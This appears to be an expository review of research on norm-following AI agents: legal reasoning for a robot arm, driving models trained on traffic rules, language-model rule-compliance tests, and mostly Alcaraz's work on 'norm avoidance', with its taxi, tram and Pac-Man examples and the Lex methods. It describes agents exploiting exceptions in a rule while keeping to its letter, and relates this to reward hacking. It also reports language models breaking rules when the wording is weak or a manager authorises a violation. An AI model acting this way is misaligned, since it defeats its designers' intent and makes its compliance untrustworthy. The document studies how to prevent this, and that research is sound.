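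An experiment with a simulated robot arm illustrates how much such errors can matter. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), the arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells, with the centre cell forbidden unless a green sign permitted it. A planner controls the arm, which doesn't learn by reinforcement. A learned model predicts from camera images where each push will leave the cube, and a legal reasoner checks the prediction. With the cube's true positions, the cube stayed entirely out of illegal cells in 93% of runs. With the predicted positions, this fell to 64.7%, although the average error was only 3 centimetres and a cell is 13 centimetres wide.

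The errors also falsely triggered a contrary-to-duty obligation, which requires a cube in the forbidden cell to leave it. The obligation came into force 129 times, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the cell. Enlarging the cube's assumed outline by 4 centimetres raised compliance to 88.7%.

Even if the measurements were correct, the meaning of a label would still depend on how the rule is read. Waldner and colleagues judged the same runs by two readings of the rule about the centre cell. The arm complied in 94.8% of runs if the rule concerns the centre of the cube, and in 65.5% if it concerns any part of the cube.

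### Driving and language models

Pac-Man has five actions and a small maze. Neufeld and colleagues name self-driving cars, which have many more norms, as a future test. Other researchers have begun to train driving models on explicit traffic rules. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that takes a camera image and a text description and outputs throttle and steering. The model first learns to imitate an expert driving program. It then learns by reinforcement from three parts of the British Highway Code, on safe speed, following distance and giving way to vulnerable road users.

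For each image, the training program samples four possible actions and calculates where each would take the car a moment later. An action earns 1 point for each rule it satisfies and loses 1 for each it violates. The program averages these points over the rules that apply, adds a small bonus for satisfied rules, and subtracts a penalty for departing from the expert's action. The car can't collect more reward by idling, because the program scores every decision separately.

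The share of rule checks that the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The best version after training always slowed down when it had to give way, which the imitating model had never done. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. Following distance improved only a little.

These results come from about 3,600 images recorded in a simulator, and the model did not drive the car in the test. The best version braked more and accelerated less than the other trained versions, and the reward did not include reaching the destination. Another neural network supplied the labels for both training and testing, so its mistakes would not show up in the results. The method counts all three rules equally, so it cannot rank them when they conflict.

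Two other driving projects do use rankings. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) trains a simulated car to cross intersections without traffic lights, with safety ranked first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark, sorts its rules into groups and lets the designer reorder the groups for each scenario. For example, the priorities that suit a quiet road may be wrong in dense traffic, where a hesitant car can confuse other drivers.

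Tests of language models have mostly measured whether an agent can work out or follow a norm without being trained on it. In *NormGym*, agents have to discover an unstated norm. After 200 steps to do so, the best language model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test games. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned.

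*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave language models an explicit rule and varied its wording and the fine for breaking it. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 almost always complied, whether the rule used "must" or a weaker verb. Compliance by Grok and DeepSeek collapsed when the wording was weaker than a command, while Gemini's failures depended on the size of the fine. Compliance also collapsed across the models when a manager authorised a violation. A fine in a prompt differs from a punishment in a restraining bolt because the model only reads about the fine and has not learned from paying it.

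## Agents that avoid a norm without breaking it

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses the term norm avoidance for an agent following the letter of a norm but using a loophole to get round its purpose. Alcaraz describes a simulated taxi that may exceed the speed limit only if its passenger is late. The taxi learned to wait for evening, when the game's rules count every passenger as late, and then drove fast. People do this too. For example, dog adoptions rose worldwide during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because dog owners could still go out for walks.

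### How the taxi learned to wait

The taxi runs on π-NoCCHIO, an architecture that Alcaraz built on Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning. After every step, a program called the judge combines arguments from models of the stakeholders, here the taxi company and the police, to decide whether the taxi has violated a norm. For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's argument is that taxis have to let passengers in and out, and the police's counterargument is that this is no excuse if there is a parking space nearby. The judge accepts an argument if nothing attacks it or if other accepted arguments defeat its attackers. If the judge accepts an argument for an exception, it records no violation.

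The taxi ranks compliance above reward, so no reward can make it speed illegally when it has a legal alternative. But it decides when to pick up its passenger, and any passenger it carries in the evening counts as late, which makes speeding legal. In the version of the game where it learned to wait, the taxi lost no points for steps without a passenger. With a passenger, it lost 1 point for each slow step and half a point for each fast one. It scored 140.5, which is 145 points for collecting and delivering the passenger minus 4.5 for nine fast steps. Nine slow steps would have lost it 9 points, so it gained 4.5 points by making its passenger wait until evening.

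A larger punishment for speeding would not have helped, because the taxi committed no violation. Alcaraz finds the same incentive in a Pac-Man norm that forbids eating ghosts but allows Pac-Man to eat an orange ghost next to him, as self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so Pac-Man has a reason to approach the orange one. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* that methods for teaching agents norms often face this problem.

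### What counts as avoidance

Alcaraz distinguishes non-compliance from violation. An agent fails to comply when it does what a norm forbids, whether or not an exception applies. It violates the norm only if no exception applies. A step is norm avoidant if an exception applies, the agent fails to comply, and neither of these excuses holds:

1. Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and the agent has no compliant path to its goal.
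2. The agent brought about the exception on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every compliant path to that goal would have done so.

Alcaraz writes that "at least one" of the two conditions is not met, which would require an agent to have both excuses at once. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road would then count as avoiding a norm, but Alcaraz marks this behaviour as correct, so one excuse must be enough.

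Reward hacking is a related problem, in which an agent scores well on a reward that fails to capture what the designer wanted. For example, a taxi rewarded for each pickup might let its passenger out and pick them up again, or a merchant might idle to collect rewards for compliance. Alcaraz treats norm avoidance as separate because the agent still does its task, though not in the way people expect. The distinction is thin, because norm avoidance is a kind of reward hacking if the written norms are seen as part of an imperfect measure of what the designer wants.

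Ordinary planning can also make a norm irrelevant. A merchant that takes a road without trees has no chance to break the ban on felling them there. It complies at every step, so the definition does not apply.

### Hard cases

Suppose a driver in a hurry chooses a motorway without a speed limit over a shorter road with one. Whether this avoids the norm depends on how the norm is worded. If it is "on roads with a limit, do not exceed 130 km/h", its condition is false on the motorway, so the norm is not in force and the driver avoids nothing. If it is "do not exceed 130 km/h, except on motorways without a limit", driving faster counts as avoidance, because the driver brought about the exception and could have stayed below 130 anyway.

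Both versions forbid the same driving. In methods based on temporal logic, the designer builds each exception into the rule's condition, so the difference between the versions is lost. A program given only the resulting formula cannot apply Alcaraz's definition.

An agent can also avoid a norm by bringing about an exception to it. Alcaraz describes a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It lingers at a stop to pick up more passengers, then speeds to make up the time. This is avoidance, because the tram could have left on time. But if the designer lists serving that busy stop as a separate goal, that goal can excuse the delay, even though the tram behaves identically. Alcaraz would likewise excuse people who wanted a dog regardless of the lockdown, but for an artificial agent the designer's list of goals takes the place of a motive.

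Waiting for a norm to lapse can be harmless. A neighbour who waits until eight o'clock to mow the lawn respects a ban on noise before eight, and the definition gives the right answer because the ban is no longer in force. Its answer is more doubtful for a merchant that is allowed to fell a tree only from step 15 on and waits beside the tree until then. The exception begins at step 15 whatever the merchant does, but the merchant could reach the market without felling anything, so the first excuse does not apply.

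By the same reasoning, a blind customer who takes a guide dog into a restaurant that otherwise bans dogs is avoiding the ban if a friend could have guided them. Alcaraz defends a stricter standard for machines on the grounds that people have a right to use exceptions, whereas artificial agents have no rights and should behave ideally, not just permissibly. But this assumes that the ideal is to obey the general rule even when an exception applies, which does not follow from a permission for guide dogs.

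### Tracking who caused the exception

To reduce avoidance, Alcaraz gives the agent more information during training. For each norm, it receives three signals after every step:

D = −1 if an exception applies, and 0 otherwise

C = −1 if the agent fails to comply, and 0 otherwise

V = min(0, C − D)

V is −1 only if the agent fails to comply and no exception applies, so it marks violations. The agent learns a Q-function for each signal. For D, the update target is

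target = min( D, highest Q_D in the next state )

The agent does not add up the values of D, because an exception often lasts many steps. A sum would make a longer route look worse than a shorter one, and the agent would seem responsible for the exception merely because its route took longer. Alcaraz does not add up the values of C or V either, so ten future violations of a norm count no more than one. He allows a sum for V where the number or duration of violations matters.

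An agent is responsible for an exception if it takes action a in state s although some other action x has

Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a)

At the tram stop, leaving on time has value 0 and lingering has value −1, so a tram that lingers is responsible for being late. For a car facing an obstacle on the only road, every action has value −1, so the car is not responsible. The agent remembers its responsibility for the rest of the run. Another signal, C†, is −1 only if the agent fails to comply with a norm and is responsible for the exception to it. The agent can learn this signal only after it has learned Q_C and Q_D, so training has two stages.

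### Three rankings

The three proposed methods all choose actions by a strict ranking and differ in what they rank:

- Lex minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions the agent caused (C†), and then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two criteria before reward. It reaches as many goals as possible, then minimises all non-compliance, whoever caused the exception.
- Lex-O works like Lex-C but forgives some exceptions that the agent caused. It does so if the agent earlier took an action that served a goal, minimised violations and did not require it to exploit an exception it had caused.

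Alcaraz tested them in six small environments without random outcomes. The environments differ in whether the agent causes the exception, whether a compliant path to the goal exists, and whether a second goal requires causing the exception. In the smart-grid cases, an agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool.

| Situation | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
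|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road blocked, no detour | drives on pavement | drives on pavement | drives on pavement | drives on pavement |
| Road blocked, detour available | drives on pavement | drives on pavement | takes detour | takes detour |
| Smart grid | buys illegally | does not buy | does not buy | does not buy |
| Smart grid, sharing with neighbours is a second goal | buys illegally | shares, does not buy | shares, does not buy | shares and buys |
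| Tram | lingers, then speeds | leaves on time | leaves on time | leaves on time |
| Tram, serving a busy stop is a second goal | speeds illegally | lingers, keeps to the limit | lingers, keeps to the limit | lingers, keeps to the limit |
| Correct by Alcaraz's standard | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Lex fails when a detour is available because the car did not cause the obstacle, so driving on the pavement incurs no penalty under C†. Lex-C takes the detour because it ranks full compliance above reward. Lex-C also won't buy energy after sharing some with the neighbours, because sharing brought about the exception. Lex-O allows the purchase because sharing served a separate goal. Alcaraz concedes that some may disagree with this and recommends Lex-C to those who do.

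Where a method rated two paths equally good, the results show the worse one, which makes the test stricter. But the tests judge correctness by the same definition that guided the design of the methods. Lex-O's perfect score shows that it implements this definition in the six cases, but doesn't show that the definition is right. The comparison policy is also weak, because it maximises reward alone and breaks the norm in three cases. The taxi's rule, which ranks violations first and reward second, would have been a more informative comparison. The tests also leave out the taxi game.

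Lex-C and Lex-O have a drawback that hardly shows in the six cases. Because they rank full compliance above reward, the agent uses a permission only when a goal requires it. A Pac-Man that may eat blue ghosts would leave them alone unless the designer listed eating them as a goal. Lex-O's forgiveness, as Alcaraz defines it, also isn't tied to a particular norm. An agent that has once pursued a goal innocently could later cause an unrelated exception and exploit it to reach another goal. The test environments are too short for this to happen.

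All three methods rank avoiding violations above doing the task, so they also share a weakness of strict rankings. If every way of doing the task carries a small risk of a violation, the agent may not do it at all. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin for environments with random outcomes but did not test one with these methods. He writes in his closing summary that the strategies eliminated norm avoidance, but he acknowledges in his chapter on future work that no existing method ensures its absence. The results support only the second, more cautious statement, because they come from six small environments.

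### Judging motives without foresight

Alcaraz's agent does not know in advance which state an action will lead to, or whether the action will cause a violation or an exception. It finds out by acting, as model-free agents generally do. Supplying this knowledge beforehand would become impractical in large environments. Lex-C and Lex-O still need a list of goals, but Lex does not.

This makes it harder to judge whether the agent avoided a norm deliberately. We would judge a person by asking whether they foresaw the exception and acted to bring it about. The tram's Q-values show that lingering leads to an exception, but not whether the tram lingered in order to speed. Alcaraz's test of responsibility compares two numbers instead of considering motive.

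The comparison also has no margin, so an agent is responsible if it picks an action with a Q_D of −0.101 when another has −0.100. Learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so in an environment with random outcomes, nearly every choice could make the agent responsible for something.

A planner with an environment model could test more directly whether the tram lingers because of the exception, by deleting the exception from the norm and planning again. If the tram still lingers when it may never speed, the exception is not the reason. A designer with a simulator could get similar evidence by retraining the agent without the exception, which takes longer but does not require the agent to predict outcomes.

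### Could the agent have done otherwise?

The test of responsibility rests on the argument that an agent is to blame for bringing about an exception only if it could have made the exception less likely. If none of its actions would have done so, it had no control and is not responsible. Alcaraz cites the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees in support of this step.

On Alcaraz's view, an agent can be wrong to use an exception it did not cause if it could have reached its goal while complying with the norm. In the example of the blocked road with a detour, the car did not put the obstacle there, but it could have complied by going round.

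The test of responsibility can be too lenient. Suppose the tram lingers so that it can speed later, but a broken signal would have made it late anyway. No action would have prevented the delay, so the tram is not responsible under the test. This may be a fair judgement of blame, but it is little use to a designer, because the same policy will make the tram linger when the signal works. The test can also miss responsibility when agents cooperate. If two agents each bring about the exception to the other's norm, neither has caused the exception to its own norm. Alcaraz leaves such cases to future work.

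In other cases, the test is too harsh. A tram that waits for a wheelchair user to board could have left without them, so it is responsible for being late. Under Lex, it is therefore not allowed to use the exception for late trams, although most people would not accuse it of exploiting a loophole.

### Should the author rewrite the norm?

One can also object that a norm with a loophole is badly written, and that its author should amend it instead of making the agent guess its purpose. The taxi game supports this objection, because its rules count every passenger carried in the evening as late. Elsewhere in the thesis, Alcaraz uses a better rule, under which a customer is late if the taxi can't reach the destination by the target time. This rule would not let the taxi speed just because it was evening, but the taxi could still dawdle until the customer really was late, and then speed. To close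 that loophole, the norm's author would have to exclude delays the taxi caused, which again requires a test of responsibility.

Alcaraz replies that careful drafting is not a plausible solution, because designers have often overlooked conceptual flaws, such as integer overflows and biased data. This is a good reason not to rely on drafting alone, but a weaker argument against amending a norm after watching an agent exploit it in a simulator. Some loopholes, however, cannot be closed without harming people who aren't exploiting them. For example, a law against adopting dogs during a lockdown would also have stopped people who just wanted a dog.

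Leaving the correction to the agent has its own risk, because authors sometimes want people to seek out an exception. For example, a city may let electric cars use bus lanes to encourage people to buy them. Somebody who buys one for this reason is doing what the city hoped, but by Alcaraz's definition is avoiding the norm whenever the ordinary lane would do. An agent cannot tell from the written rule whether its author wanted people to seek out the exception. The author can clarify this if somebody notices the behaviour. Counting violations would not reveal it, but a designer could use the signals C and D to list every step at which the agent used an exception, and ask the author about those.
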